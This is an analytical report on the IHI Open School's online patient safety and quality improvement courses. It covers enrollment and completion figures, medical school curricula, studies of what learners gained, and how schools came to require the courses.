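| Finished a course | 9,000 | about 24% |
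| Finished all the courses and earned the certificate | 700 | about 2% |

Another 8,000 faculty members and deans had registered, about one for every five students and residents.

A completion rate of 24% looks low even for free online courses. *Health Care Workers' Motivations for Enrolling in Massive Open Online Courses* reports completion rates for seven free courses from the World Health Organization (WHO) and Stanford University. Of the 856,263 people enrolled by September 2021, 36% finished, and the rate among practicing health workers was 43%. But those people had signed up for a particular course, whereas IHI was counting accounts on its website. Some of the 29,000 who had finished nothing by September 2010 may never have meant to take a course, and others had probably only just registered.

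The 2% who earned the certificate also had little time to do it. In May 2009 the Open School offered only six courses, and IHI was still building the rest of the set that the certificate would require, so students who finished all six had to come back later for the others. It is fairer to count only the 9,000 people who had finished at least one course. Of these, 700, or about 8%, had finished them all.

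### Larger numbers, with fewer dates

The IHI Open School's Emory chapter reports much larger figures on an undated recruiting page, where it says that 238,357 students and residents had completed one course and 46,883 had completed all 16. The first number presumably includes the second. The count of 16 suggests that the figures date from 2016 or earlier, because the certificate has had 13 courses since its redesign that year.

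About 20% of the people who had finished at least one course had now finished them all, up from 8% in 2010. Over that time, the number who had finished at least one course grew 26-fold, and the number who had finished every course grew 67-fold.

Required assignments may explain part of this rise, because students whose schools expect the certificate can't stop after one course. Henry's *Med schools focus on quality improvement, patient safety* reports, for example, that Michigan State University's College of Osteopathic Medicine planned a curriculum that would let all students entering their clinical placements earn IHI's Basic Certificate. But IHI's counts don't separate required completions from voluntary ones, so nobody outside IHI can test this explanation. A simpler possibility is that students had had years to work through the courses by the time of the later count. The Emory chapter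 was also promoting the certificate as something to put on a CV before applying for residency, which gave volunteers a reason to finish.

IHI's closest thing to a dated later count is in a press release, probably from December 2018, for its 30th National Forum, an annual conference. BioSpace's copy, *Health and Health Care Quality Improvers from 56 Countries Gather*, describes the Open School as a community of "more than 700,000 interprofessional learners" from universities, organizations and health systems. An undated IHI flyer gives a higher figure of more than 800,000 "learners taking courses".

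Neither document defines "learner". If it means anyone with an account, these totals are registrations, like the 38,000 of 2010, and most of the people counted may never have finished a course. The totals also include hospital and health system staff, whom the 2010 and Emory figures leave out. Dividing 46,883 by 700,000 would therefore not give a valid completion rate.

### How many people are behind 9 million completions?

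The figure of more than 9 million from IHI is a count of courses completed since 2008. If every completion belonged to someone who took exactly the 13 certificate courses, the number of people would be

9,000,000 ÷ 13 ≈ 692,000.

If everyone had stopped after one course, 9 million completions would mean 9 million people. The Emory chapter's figures help narrow this range. The 46,883 people who finished all 16 courses account for 750,128 completions, and another 191,474 people finished at least one course each. That makes at least 941,602 completions by 238,357 people, or about four per person. If later learners also averaged four courses, 9 million completions would mean about 2.3 million people. The true average was probably higher, and the number of people therefore lower, because many of the 191,474 must have finished more than one course.

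Many of these people were already working. IHI reports that users have redeemed 1.7 million continuing education credits, which licensed professionals collect to keep their licenses and students rarely need. ACQUIRE's *Transforming Healthcare through Quality Improvement* lists the 13 certificate courses at 17.5 credit hours, or about 1.35 per course. At that rate, 1.7 million credits would represent about 1.26 million course completions, or 14% of the total. The professionals' share is likely to be larger, since some will have taken courses without claiming credits.

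ACQUIRE enrolled more than 1,000 health workers from ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa in the certificate courses, at no charge to them. The 816 who finished included pharmacists, government officials and finance professionals. Each completed 13 courses, so these 816 people added 10,608 to IHI's count of completions. About four in five of those enrolled finished, far above any rate in IHI's student figures. People who join an organized group are probably more committed to begin with, but the difference suggests that completion depends heavily on whether someone organizes the learners.

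The 9 million also includes students whose schools required the courses. *Interactive Patient Safety and Quality Improvement capstone during transition-to-residency program* describes a medical school that requires its students to complete IHI modules. At East Tennessee State University, second-year medical students had to take four lessons from IHI's first two safety courses before a case discussion, according to ETSU's *Health Care Quality Improvement* (2019). These students learned from the courses like anyone else, but their completions aren't evidence that students sought out the subject.

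### What medical schools taught when the Open School began

In three counts from around the time of the launch, 67%, 25% and 10% of US or North American medical schools taught patient safety.

The highest figure comes from the LCME. In 2007–08, two-thirds of 126 schools (about 84) told it that at least one required course included patient safety, according to American Medical News' *Safety on the syllabus* (2010). In a more recent version of the survey, whose wording appears in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Curriculum Reports*, schools check a box for each topic that a required course includes and aren't asked for hours. If the earlier survey worked the same way, a school with a single lecture counted the same as one with a month-long course.

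American Medical News compared this with a survey of 83 clerkship directors, the faculty members who run students' clinical placements, and reported that only 25% of schools had a "well-designed" patient safety curriculum. *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2009) reports in its abstract that 25% of the directors said their schools had "explicit" curricula. That doesn't support "well-designed", because an explicit curriculum can be badly designed. A school without one can also teach safety well across several courses.

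The survey dates from 2006, two years before the Open School, and 83 of the 110 directors, all in internal medicine, replied. Schools with a safety curriculum were more likely to teach it before the clinical placements, so some directors may not have known about it, and the 25% who reported one could be too low. Nearly three times as many directors (72%) thought that medical schools should teach patient safety.

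The lowest count comes from Kane, Brannen and Kern (2008), in *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States*. They searched an AAMC database in which schools described their courses, using "patient safety" and related terms. For students graduating in 2007 and 2008, 13 of 125 schools (10.4%) listed any patient safety content, whether required or elective. No school listed any for classes that graduated before 2004. On closer review, Kane and colleagues found that many of the courses did not cover safety in the Institute of Medicine's sense of freedom from accidental injury by medical care. But the search could find only what schools had entered, and they may have abbreviated their entries or used other words.

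All three results could be true at once. Most schools mentioned patient safety somewhere in a required course, a quarter had something that a clerkship director would call a curriculum, and one in ten had recorded it under that name. Students who wanted to read about it might not have found much either. Kane and colleagues checked the contents pages and indexes of 28 current medical textbooks and found patient safety or a related term in only 15, including all the anesthesia and emergency medicine textbooks but none of the neurology ones.

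Even the schools that taught the subject gave it little time. David Nash, the founding dean of Thomas Jefferson University's School of Population Health, told American Medical News that a typical medical student got "one day in four years" of real teaching from an expert in quality and safety. Nash was campaigning for more such teaching and cited no survey for this average. Caitlin Schaninger, by then about to graduate from the University of Chicago, could not recall any time set aside for her whole class to study these topics.

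Nash also served on the panel behind *Unmet Needs*, the Lucian Leape Institute's report of March 2010. The National Patient Safety Foundation, which then ran the institute, brought together 40 medical educators and specialists. They concluded that medical schools were not adequately teaching students the basic knowledge and skills for safe care. Dennis O'Leary, who led the panel, added that most faculty had little training in the subject and didn't know how best to teach it.

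The report recommended that schools teach patient safety as a science, including how systems contribute to human error and how to redesign them. Training would begin in medical school and continue through residency, and schools would give faculty incentives to learn the subject. The report also called on both accreditors, the LCME and the ACGME, to expand their standards. Neither responded directly to the report, according to American Medical News. The institute that criticized the schools later became part of IHI, but in 2010 it was a separate organization.

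### Formal teaching since 2012

The best evidence of growth comes from a repeat of the clerkship directors' survey. Jain, Aiyer and colleagues (2015) found in *A National Assessment on Patient Safety Curricula in Undergraduate Medical Education* that 41 directors, or 45.6% of those who answered the question, said in 2012 that their school had a patient safety curriculum. That is a rise of about 20 percentage points in six years, too large to put down to chance in samples of this size.

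Only 15 directors, or 20% of those who answered, were satisfied with students' competence in safety at the end of the placement, so having a curriculum did not guarantee that it worked. When asked about barriers to teaching the subject, 78% chose a lack of faculty time, 65% a lack of trained faculty, and only 38% the lack of a mandate from the dean's office. Many schools had too few people able to teach safety, so a mandate alone would not have been enough.

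Later surveys covered quality improvement or broader subjects, so they don't continue this series. *Creating a Quality Improvement Course for Undergraduate Medical Education* (2018) reports that more than half of US medical schools had begun teaching quality improvement. *Population Health in the Medical School Curriculum* (Morse, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of US schools about their teaching on the health of whole populations. Of the 41 schools that took part, 34 (83%) taught quality improvement, but only 16 (39%) required students to complete an improvement project, which is fewer than half of the schools that taught the subject. Schools that cared about population health were probably more likely to reply, so 83% may be too high for all US schools. The gap between the two percentages is more reliable because both come from the same schools.

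A larger study, by the American Medical Association (AMA), covered health systems science, a broad field that includes quality improvement, teamwork, health policy and the cost of care. The researchers got answers from 140 of the country's 155 MD schools in 2020–21 and checked them against curriculum maps and school websites. *How health systems science transforms future-physician training*, by Robeznieks, reports that they judged 47% of schools to have "meaningfully" integrated the field, 14% deeply and 33% moderately. Another 28% taught it in isolation from the rest of the curriculum, and the remaining 25% taught it only sparsely.

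The AMA funds work on health systems science and publishes a textbook on it, so it had an interest in finding progress, but it found that over half of schools fell short of meaningful integration. The study can't show how many schools taught patient safety or quality improvement in particular, since a school could do well on health policy and barely mention medical error. Musick notes in *Challenges and Barriers to Integrating Health Systems Science in Medical School Curricula* that schools also concentrated this teaching in the years before students start their main clinical placements. At that stage, students have few patients or wards of their own to apply it to.

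The AAMC has collected more recent curriculum data in a new survey since 2023, but only authorized staff at medical schools and other member institutions can see the detailed results. As of late 2026, the public front page of AAMC's *Curriculum Reports* featured summaries on nutrition, addiction medicine and artificial intelligence, among other topics, but none on patient safety or quality improvement. All the schools that answered the nutrition questions had the subject in their required curriculum, up from 89% five years earlier, but the AAMC has featured no comparable figure for patient safety.

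### Nursing schools and other countries

The US surveys cover only medical schools, but *Patient safety topics, especially the second victim phenomenon, are neglected*, a study of European universities, also covers nursing schools. Half of the nursing schools and 60% of the medical schools taught none of the study's patient safety topics. These included every medical school studied in Croatia, Italy and North Macedonia, and every nursing school studied in Denmark, Estonia and Malta.

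The study looked at curricula online, so it could have missed teaching that a school doesn't describe on its website or lists under another name. A result of zero for a whole country may partly reflect how its universities publish their courses. But if the true shares are near these figures, many European students in the 2020s were in much the same position as the American students for whom IHI created the Open School in 2008.

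Some schools elsewhere teach the subject at length. Aga Khan University in Karachi gave medical and nursing students a four-and-a-half-day course in 2021 and 2022, adapted from one at Johns Hopkins University. The course included case discussions and practical workshops, according to *Exploring medical and nursing students' perceptions about a patient safety course*. Five groups took it, three of them nursing students.

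### A few hours for everyone, or many for volunteers

On hours alone, the certificate compares well with what schools provided. The WHO's 2009 curriculum guide sets out 11 topics and allows 60 to 90 minutes for each, or 11 to 16.5 hours in total. Few schools seem to have come close to that total. *Patient safety in undergraduate medical education*, an account of new teaching at a Hamburg medical school, cites a review of 26 safety curricula, a third of which lasted about two to six hours. Teachers are more likely to write up an ambitious course than a single lecture, so the typical school probably offered less than these published courses. The article *Patient safety* describes a five-hour course for senior medical students in the UK and a ten-hour one at Johns Hopkins, which later added three days in the second year.

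| Teaching | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| One certificate course from IHI, on average | 1.4 hours |
| UK course on error in health care | 5 hours |
| Johns Hopkins, first-year course | 10 hours |
| WHO guide, all 11 topics | 11–16.5 hours |
| IHI's Basic Certificate, all 13 courses | 17.75 hours |
| Aga Khan University course | 4.5 days |
| Vanderbilt's required quality improvement course | 48 hours |

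Vanderbilt's medical school has required its course since January 2015. The course takes four hours a week for three separate months and pairs students with faculty sponsors and improvement specialists, which no set of online lessons offers. But the Open School certificate was longer than most of the other courses here and was available to students whose schools taught nothing on the subject.

Most Open School students, however, did not finish the full set of courses. In the Emory chapter, four in five of those who finished at least one course did not finish the set. Someone who completed a single course spent an hour or two on the subject, about as long as the WHO guide allows for one topic.

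Formal teaching reached more people at first. If each of the roughly 84 schools that reported required teaching in 2007–08 had 100 students in a class, together they would have reached 8,400 new students a year, in one profession and one country. The Open School took two years to get 9,000 students and residents through a course, drawing on every health profession and dozens of countries. It grew quickly after that. If the Emory figures date from 2016, the school reached an average of about 30,000 new people a year after its launch. That is a large number for a free program, but a small share of the people training for health professions worldwide.

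The two kinds of teaching also reached different students. If ten students in a class of 100 volunteer and earn the certificate, they spend a total of 177.5 hours on the subject. If the school instead requires a two-hour session, the class spends 200. The totals are similar, but when only the volunteers study the subject, 90 students get no teaching on it, and they are probably the ones least interested in it.

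How much this matters depends on what the teaching is for. A hospital needs some people who can run an improvement project, and it makes sense for them to be volunteers with many hours of training. But it needs everyone to report near misses and question doubtful doses, including people who would never have signed up for a course on safety. Even a short required session can reach those people, which a voluntary program can't do.

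Formal teaching can be selective too. East Carolina University's medical school gives all its students a course on health systems, but its more advanced program in quality and safety takes up to ten students a year. Because some schools assign IHI's courses, adding IHI's totals to those from a survey of formal curricula could count some students twice.

Emory has taught quality and safety both in its formal curriculum and through an Open School chapter. Henry reports that the medical school was adding the subject to all four years of the degree, with third-year students leaving their clinical placements to discuss safety problems they had seen. The Open School chapter chose five IHI courses for an optional "QI Crash Course", which students could sign up for by email and finish in five hours.

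## What did learners gain from the courses?

Students and residents who took IHI's courses alongside classes and a project got better at planning an improvement on paper. Nearly every study evaluated the courses as one part of a larger program, so it is unclear how much the courses themselves contributed. Most studies were also small and took place at a single institution.

### A test of planning

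The Quality Improvement Knowledge Application Tool (QIKAT) tests whether people can plan an improvement themselves, which IHI's multiple-choice quizzes can't do. People taking it read a short account of something going wrong in a hospital or clinic, then answer what the aim would be, what they would measure, and what one change might be worth testing. These questions are close to the three in the Model for Improvement.

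*Quality Assessment and Improvement Curriculum (QAIC) Toolkit*, by Oyler, Vinci and colleagues, reproduces three scenarios from the University of Chicago. One takes place in an emergency department on a busy Saturday in July. An intern has quickly diagnosed and treated a woman with unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can precede a heart attack, but the patient must wait another two or three hours for a bed with a heart monitor. The first two patients of the morning are still there too. At the coffee machine, a man tells the intern that he and many others have been waiting more than two hours to be seen.

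Suppose one student answers that the aim is to make the department run better, the measure is patient satisfaction and the change is to hire more doctors. Another aims to cut the department's median wait for a ward bed from three hours to 90 minutes within three months. She would record the wait for every admitted patient and, as a first test, have staff on one ward phone the department every hour for a day to report free beds.

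The scoring system Ohio State University used gives two points for an excellent aim or one for a good aim. It adds one point each for a good measure, a feasible change and answers that all relate to each other. The second student would probably get all five points, and the first probably no more than two.

This system leaves raters to decide what counts as "excellent". The revised test, the QIKAT-R, gives them nine specific things to check in each scenario. According to the Royal College's *Sample QIKAT-R of QI Competencies*, an aim earns one point for addressing the system, one for stating a direction of change and one for a specific detail such as an amount or time frame.

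### The comparison at Ohio State

In *Effectiveness of a quality improvement curriculum for medical students*, Tartaglia and Walker (2015) gave the original QIKAT to 34 fourth-year students at Ohio State who were applying to internal medicine residencies. Twenty-two had taken an honors elective that included IHI's courses on quality improvement. The other 12 had received only the school's standard teaching on the subject, which consisted of the Institute of Medicine reports and a 60-minute online module.

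| Average result | Elective (22 students) | Standard teaching (12 students) |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario, out of 5 | 3.95 | 1.67 |
| Second scenario, out of 5 | 3.82 | 2.50 |
| Third scenario, out of 5 | 3.95 | 2.00 |
| QIKAT total, out of 15 | 11.73 | 6.17 |
| Comfort with writing an aim, from 1 to 4 | 3.32 | 3.00 |
| Comfort with PDSA cycles, from 1 to 4 | 3.32 | 1.58 |

Total scores differed by 5.56 points (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 7.04), which is too much to explain by chance, even with so few students. Tartaglia scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

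The self-ratings are less useful. The two groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they felt writing an aim. Students with only the standard teaching felt moderately comfortable, but they averaged only about two points out of five per scenario on a test where the aim is worth more than any other answer. Perhaps no one had ever criticized an aim they had written. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge in the workshops run by Baylor's chapter.

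The test scores show that the elective group could plan an improvement much better, but not that IHI's courses were the reason. The elective ran for nine months and took about 40 hours. Besides taking the courses, students wrote a reflection on writings by the surgeon Atul Gawande, attended two discussions with an expert and worked with a faculty mentor on an improvement project, such as one to reduce readmissions among patients with heart failure. IHI's certificate courses now average 1.4 hours each, so half a dozen would fill only about a fifth of the 40 hours.

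The comparison was therefore between 40 hours of varied teaching and a one-hour module with some reading, so the elective group's better results are unsurprising. The project alone could explain much of the difference, since students who have spent months working towards one aim should find it easier to write another.

The students had also chosen the elective, and there was no pretest to show whether they were already ahead. Tartaglia and Walker left it out because they thought students would learn from taking it. They asked about earlier experience of quality improvement and found no significant difference between the groups, but with only 12 students in one group, they could easily have missed a real one. They acknowledge that traits they didn't measure could have affected the scores. Ohio State later extended the teaching to all its medical students.

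### Smaller gains in studies with a pretest

Two other studies used a version of the QIKAT both before and after teaching. At Yale, 18 surgical residents earned IHI's Basic Certificate during a nine-month course that also included classes and group projects. Ahuja, Gorecka and colleagues (2021), in *A longitudinal course pilot to improve surgical resident acquisition of quality improvement*, scored the residents' aims, measures and changes in two scenarios. The averages add up to 12.56 out of 18 before the course and 14.78 after. All six parts of the score rose, but only two significantly. Fourteen residents completed the first survey and nine the last, so some of the rise could be because the stronger residents were the ones who answered twice.

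The other study, *Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students*, had both a pretest and a control group. Students in the elective, for whom IHI's courses were optional, gained 2.3 points relative to the control group. Their score barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 out of 27, while the control group's fell from 14.0 to 11.4, probably because the second set of scenarios was harder.

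| Study | Comparison | Scores as a share of the maximum | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartaglia and Walker | Standard teaching and elective, no pretest | 41% and 78% | 37 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Before and after a course with the certificate | 70% and 82% | 12 |
| *Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students* | Change in elective group, relative to controls | 49% to 48%; controls, 52% to 42% | 9 |

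In the two studies with a pretest, the gains were about a third and a quarter as large as the gap at Ohio State. The programs, scenarios and scoring systems all differed, and the Yale residents had less room to improve because they started with higher scores. Still, the smaller gains are consistent with Ohio State's honors students having been ahead of the others before the elective began. Around ten percentage points is a more cautious estimate of what such a program adds, and IHI's courses would account for only some of that gain.

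### Courses with and without a class

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Two Teaching Strategies to Improve Nursing Students Knowledge* (Maxwell, 2015) is the study that comes closest to testing the courses alone. Two groups of nursing students at a private university in the southeastern United States took ten of IHI's online modules. One group of 33 took only the modules, while the other group of 31 also attended a two-hour discussion seminar each week for eight weeks. Both groups took tests before and after.

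The seminar group did better on a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and comfort with the skills for quality improvement (p = 0.028), but the groups did not differ significantly on patient safety (p = 0.59). Maxwell nevertheless concluded that the seminar had more effect on knowledge of both subjects. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, omits the claim about patient safety.

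Students who took only the modules became more comfortable with the skills, which is some evidence that the modules helped. But there was no group without the modules, so the experiment tested the seminar instead. The seminar added 16 hours of teaching, and the students who attended it might have gained as much from 16 more hours of any teaching on the subject. The lack of a difference on safety could mean that the modules were enough by themselves, or that the study was too small to detect what the seminar added.

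It makes sense that discussion would matter more for quality improvement. A student can learn the difference between a slip and a lapse online, but usually needs a few attempts and some feedback to write a good aim.

*Virtual adaptation of traditional healthcare quality improvement training in response to COVID-19* (Khurshid, De Brún and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of improvement training that was at least partly online. About half of the programs used or adapted IHI's modules. Most studies reported good results, but the reviewers found little information on how much the online format contributed to them. No published trial seems to compare IHI's courses alone with the same number of hours in a classroom, or with no teaching.

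The courses may teach as much as a lecture would. Khurshid and colleagues cite an earlier review in which health professionals gained about as much knowledge online as face to face. They also describe a study of 143 internal medicine residents that used a flipped classroom, in which learners study online first and apply the material in class. These residents gained more knowledge than a control group and engaged more with the online modules, though many thought they had learned more in class than online.

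### Students who drop out or click through

Of the 97 nursing students who agreed to take part in Maxwell's study, only 64 completed both tests, though some of the other 33 may have finished the modules and skipped a test. At Yale, half of the residents were missing from the final survey. People who leave a study are often less interested than those who stay, so the results may overstate what a whole class would gain if it had to take the courses.

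Open books and unlimited retakes would make it easy to click through the lessons just to get the certificate. No published study seems to have measured how many people do this in IHI's courses. It would be useful to know, and a website could record how long each learner spends on a page and how many attempts each quiz takes.

At Baylor College of Medicine, residents who volunteered to teach patient safety to second-year students first had to complete seven IHI modules. The course organizers emailed them reminders and checked whether they had finished, which continued to take up the director's time during the course. This is limited evidence, but if volunteer teachers needed reminders, students with less interest in the subject will probably need them too.

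### Residents as teachers

Baylor's compulsory second-year course combined the seven modules with lectures and small-group case discussions, for a total of 10.5 hours. *Near-peers improve patient safety training in the preclinical curriculum* (Raty, Teal and colleagues, 2017) compared students' ratings of the course over four years. Each class had between 184 and 191 students, and at least 95% of them responded, so the results include students who would not have chosen the subject.

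In 2011, the first year, eight second-year students moved among 30 discussion groups to answer questions. Eighteen residents replaced them in 2012, and ratings of the course's overall quality and the clarity of its objectives rose. Ratings of the small groups did not improve until 2013, when residents took a 90-minute workshop on leading discussions and each led a single group. Students rated whether the residents had improved their understanding of how patient safety applies in clinical work. The average rose from 5.76 to 6.75 out of seven, the largest change in any rating of the residents.

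Ratings of the IHI modules stayed about the same throughout. Better discussion leaders made students value the course more, but apparently not the online part. The organizers also cut five lectures and rewrote the cases in 2013, so that year's improvement can't all be credited to the workshop. Since Raty and colleagues measured only opinions, students in the later classes may have enjoyed the course more without learning more.

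The organizers had first tried to recruit faculty to lead the groups, but only five volunteered. Many of the faculty had trained before anyone taught patient safety as a subject. Residents could lead the groups instead after completing the modules and some brief training. A test of second-year students would not measure this use of IHI's courses.

### What students say helps them

Students at the University of North Carolina had a low opinion of computer modules in general. In spring 2012, Teigland, Blasiak and colleagues surveyed the whole medical school for *Patient safety and quality improvement education* (2013), and 450 of 790 students rated teaching methods from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

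| Method | Patient safety | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes or projects, presented by physicians | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Real mistakes, presented by patients | 4.1 | Not asked |
| Improvement project with real patients | Not asked | 3.9 |
| Large lecture | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Computer modules completed alone | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Independent reading and reflection | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The survey didn't ask about IHI's courses by name, and some of the students may never have taken an online course on either subject. IHI's lessons also combine what these students disliked with what they liked, since some of the online material is patients' own accounts of harm. Lectures scored almost as badly as computer modules, so replacing an online course with a lecture would have pleased few of them.

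Teigland and colleagues point to a different result from Singapore, where 70% of students favored learning about patient safety online. They suggest that the difference may be cultural. But only 73 of 229 students answered the Singapore survey, so 70% is about 51 people (Thain, Ang and Ti, 2011, *Medical students' preferred style of learning patient safety*). The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to, because about three-quarters of the Singapore respondents supported discussing real mistakes, so many must have supported both methods. In both countries, learning from real mistakes had more support than online learning.

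Ratings of IHI's own courses are somewhat more favorable, though they come from very few people. Khurshid and colleagues describe a study of 11 residents in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), more than half of whom found the modules "extremely" or "very" worthwhile. One Ohio State student wrote that the Open School "was actually very helpful". In the preclinical elective, three students praised the optional IHI modules, while nine praised the course's own video tutorials.

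Preferences matter because students are more likely to finish a course they like. But preferences are weaker evidence of learning, and Khurshid and colleagues warn that a good reaction to training doesn't necessarily mean knowledge has increased.

### From projects to patients

Counting completed projects measures what learners do more directly. Mustafa, Gillenwater and colleagues (2020), in *QIPS CURE*, describe a program for all 66 internal medicine residents at one institution. Residents prepared for class with the Basic Certificate, then took part in workshops and projects. They completed six projects in 2014–15 and ten in each of the next three years, and presented all 36 at regional meetings. This is a good record for busy trainees, but a finished project doesn't always improve care.

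Mustafa and colleagues also compared residents who had completed the program with interns who were just starting. The interns already rated their understanding at 5.71, against 6.38 for the graduates. The two groups differed much more in how they rated their competence, with interns at 3.31 and graduates at 6.08. New doctors seem to have felt that they understood quality improvement but couldn't do it. A project should help with that more than an online course. But the two groups were different people, and the graduates had years of hospital work behind them, so some of their confidence would probably have come without the program.

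Students at the University of Florida worked to improve four student-run free clinics between July 2022 and April 2023. *Integrating a quality improvement experiential platform into medical student education* (Stanley, Kronlage and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 students mapped how patients moved through the clinics, looked for causes of delay and ran 18 PDSA cycles. The organizers encouraged them to earn the Basic Certificate but didn't require it.

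Fifteen of the 23 students in the clinic project answered a survey on their attitudes, knowledge and skills. They scored 187 on average, compared with 149 for 43 students who had not taken part. However, students rated themselves, and the groups were very different to begin with. Thirteen of the 15 were enrolled in the school's optional track in patient safety and quality, which includes the Basic Certificate, compared with five of the 43 others. The survey therefore can't show how much of the difference in scores came from the clinic project, the track or IHI's courses.

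The Florida study also measured the length of visits, which patients would notice. The median visit fell from 125.3 minutes to 112.7, a reduction of 10.1%, and the run chart showed a shift. The study had no comparison clinic, and the chart left out 12 weeks in which at least one clinic had no data. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have shortened the visits. They give no balancing measure to show whether faster visits made any part of the care worse. Even so, these students tried to find out whether their work had changed anything for patients, and most of the other studies did not measure this.

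Sathi, Huang and colleagues (2023) also designed their teaching with patients in mind. Residents at Tufts Medical Center took IHI modules and a workshop, received data on their own clinic's patients and ran a PDSA cycle to address gaps in care.

Evidence on harm is even harder to find. One study in Khurshid and colleagues' review followed hospital teams through a series of webinars based on IHI's methods and aimed at preventing falls. Minor injuries from falls became significantly less common, but total falls and major injuries did not. Those teams were already working together on a single problem, so we can infer little from their results about a student who takes 13 general courses and starts work on a ward years later.

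However, researchers can follow learners into their careers. *Sustained Implementation of Quality Improvement Practices Is Observed in Early Career Physicians* tracks doctors who had completed an improvement curriculum during their neurology residency. Tartaglia and Walker acknowledged that they had no such data on their own students.

A randomized trial is possible too. *Clinical and Educational Outcomes of an Integrated Inpatient Quality Improvement Curriculum* (2016) describes one at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, where some groups of residents started the program early and others late. The late groups served as controls until they started, so nobody had to miss the teaching. A medical school could do the same with IHI's courses by assigning them to a random half of a class in the fall and the other half in the spring, and giving everyone the QIKAT in between. Comparing the two halves'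 scores would show what the courses teach by themselves. Researchers would need many more learners and several years to find out whether the courses prevent harm, because serious errors are rare in any one doctor's work and usually involve other people.

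## How did the courses enter required teaching?

In most of the documented cases, faculty or program directors decided to assign the courses, then added classes and usually a supervised project. At a few schools, students had taken up the courses first. In residency programs, an accreditor's rule could prompt the decision. Nobody seems to have counted how many schools require the courses.

O'Reilly reported in May 2009 that four North American medical schools had already used IHI's material. In *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers*, Duncan said that many faculty members were working the content into their own courses and sharing it with colleagues.

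By February 2017, according to Madigosky and colleagues, more than 1,000 universities and hospitals had used the courses "in some capacity". That could include a lecturer who once assigned a 15-minute lesson or a nursing school that requires every student to complete the certificate. The count combines hospitals training their staff with universities teaching students, and it presumably includes places that have since stopped. In an undated post for the Harvard Macy Institute promoting their guide, the same three writers said that more than 1,500 institutions had "integrated" the courses. The post is probably only a little later than the guide, since it gives a slightly higher number of chapters. An increase of 500 institutions in that time seems unlikely, so IHI may have counted differently. Neither figure shows how many schools made the courses compulsory.

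Some schools already taught quality and safety themselves. In April 2009 IHI asked students and faculty to search their curricula for these subjects, and IHI Open School's *Chapter Challenge* (2009) lists the findings from nine universities. Duke's medical students took a week-long patient safety course and had to complete an improvement project during their family medicine placement. The University of Oslo required its medical students to take courses relevant to quality. Only Duke's entry mentions the use of IHI's material in teaching, where the Department of Medicine showed IHI videos in lectures. The people who responded probably came from schools with more to report than most.

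### Four ways to assign the courses

Madigosky and colleagues wrote their guide using a 2016 survey of hundreds of faculty members who taught with the courses. They describe four main arrangements and estimate how long the lessons take, but not how many hours faculty need.

| Arrangement | Time for each learner | Work for faculty |
|---|---|---|
| A lesson or course added to an existing class | 15–45 minutes per lesson | One teacher chooses it and connects it to the class, often without needing approval |
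| A new class built on the courses | About 1.4 hours per course, plus class time | A teacher designs the class, and the program's leaders decide how it counts towards the degree |
| The certificate as a stand-alone requirement | 17.75 hours, usually outside class or clinical duties | Someone collects the certificates and follows up with people who haven't finished |
| A coordinated program over one or several years | The courses, plus classes and often a project | Teachers from different classes or years plan the sequence together, and some supervise projects |

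The four lessons that ETSU assigned before a case discussion, which would take one to three hours, are an example of the first arrangement. The University of Colorado uses PS 105, on responding to adverse events, in a similar way. Medical students take the course, then hear from a panel of patients, caregivers and hospital representatives who have been involved in such events. Afterward, they have small-group discussions and do a role-play. The online course saves the faculty a lecture, but they still have to organize the panel and lead the groups.

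A stand-alone requirement is the easiest kind for a school to add because the timetable can stay the same. Learners have to find the time themselves, and they may need more than IHI estimates. The Patient Voices Network offered the certificate to patient volunteers in British Columbia and told them that most of the courses took 90 to 120 minutes, and that some had taken earlier participants much longer. At 90 to 120 minutes each, 13 courses would take 19.5 to 26 hours. Patients may work more slowly than nursing or medical students, who already know the vocabulary. Madigosky and colleagues advise teachers with a full syllabus to shorten or remove something else, and IHI's *Quality Improvement Curriculum Checklist* suggests giving learners protected time away from clinical duties.

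Projects need more from faculty than the courses do. Madigosky and colleagues describe resident projects on three scales. A team on one ward, led by the physician who already supervises it, can test changes for two weeks to two months. A project covering a whole unit typically lasts two to six months and needs a leader who is responsible for the unit's quality. A project across several units can last a year or more and is led by a director of quality or a clinical leader of similar rank. In the short projects, trainees can pick a problem that bothers them, but the permanent staff get a new team with a new aim every month or so and may tire of it. The longer projects can change more, but the hospital usually chooses the problem.

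A school may also have to win over its teachers. Madigosky and colleagues warn that some will oppose adding the courses in any form to a crowded curriculum. Connie Boerst, the president of Bellin College in Wisconsin, went through one course page by page at a faculty meeting to show that it was more than "busy work". East Carolina University required faculty members in a year-long teaching fellowship to earn the Basic Certificate and complete an improvement project.

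### From electives to whole classes at Ohio State and Vanderbilt

At Ohio State, the faculty acted first. The honors elective whose students did well on the QIKAT admitted only six to eight students a year. Its teachers used IHI's modules and assigned readings for much of the content, so that students could study on their own schedule and the expert could use their time for discussion.

In August 2012 the medical school extended this teaching to all its students as part of a new curriculum called Lead.Serve.Inspire. During their first 18 months, students complete the IHI modules and attend sessions with an expert. During their clinical training, they then run short improvement projects in small groups, with help from a faculty expert and one of the institution's quality managers. The school made the change before it had the full results from the elective, on which Tartaglia and Walker were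 still collecting data in 2013.

Vanderbilt has required its medical students to take a quality improvement course since January 2015. It is unclear who proposed the course. The student chapter was planning an elective in 2009, but nothing on record connects that plan to the course that began six years later.

Students take the 48-hour course in their third or fourth year. The instruction includes IHI's modules, readings and weekly assignments. Students find their own faculty sponsors, and the medical center provides the improvement specialists. Students then carry out a project with two plan-do-study-act (PDSA) cycles and present it as a poster on the last day.

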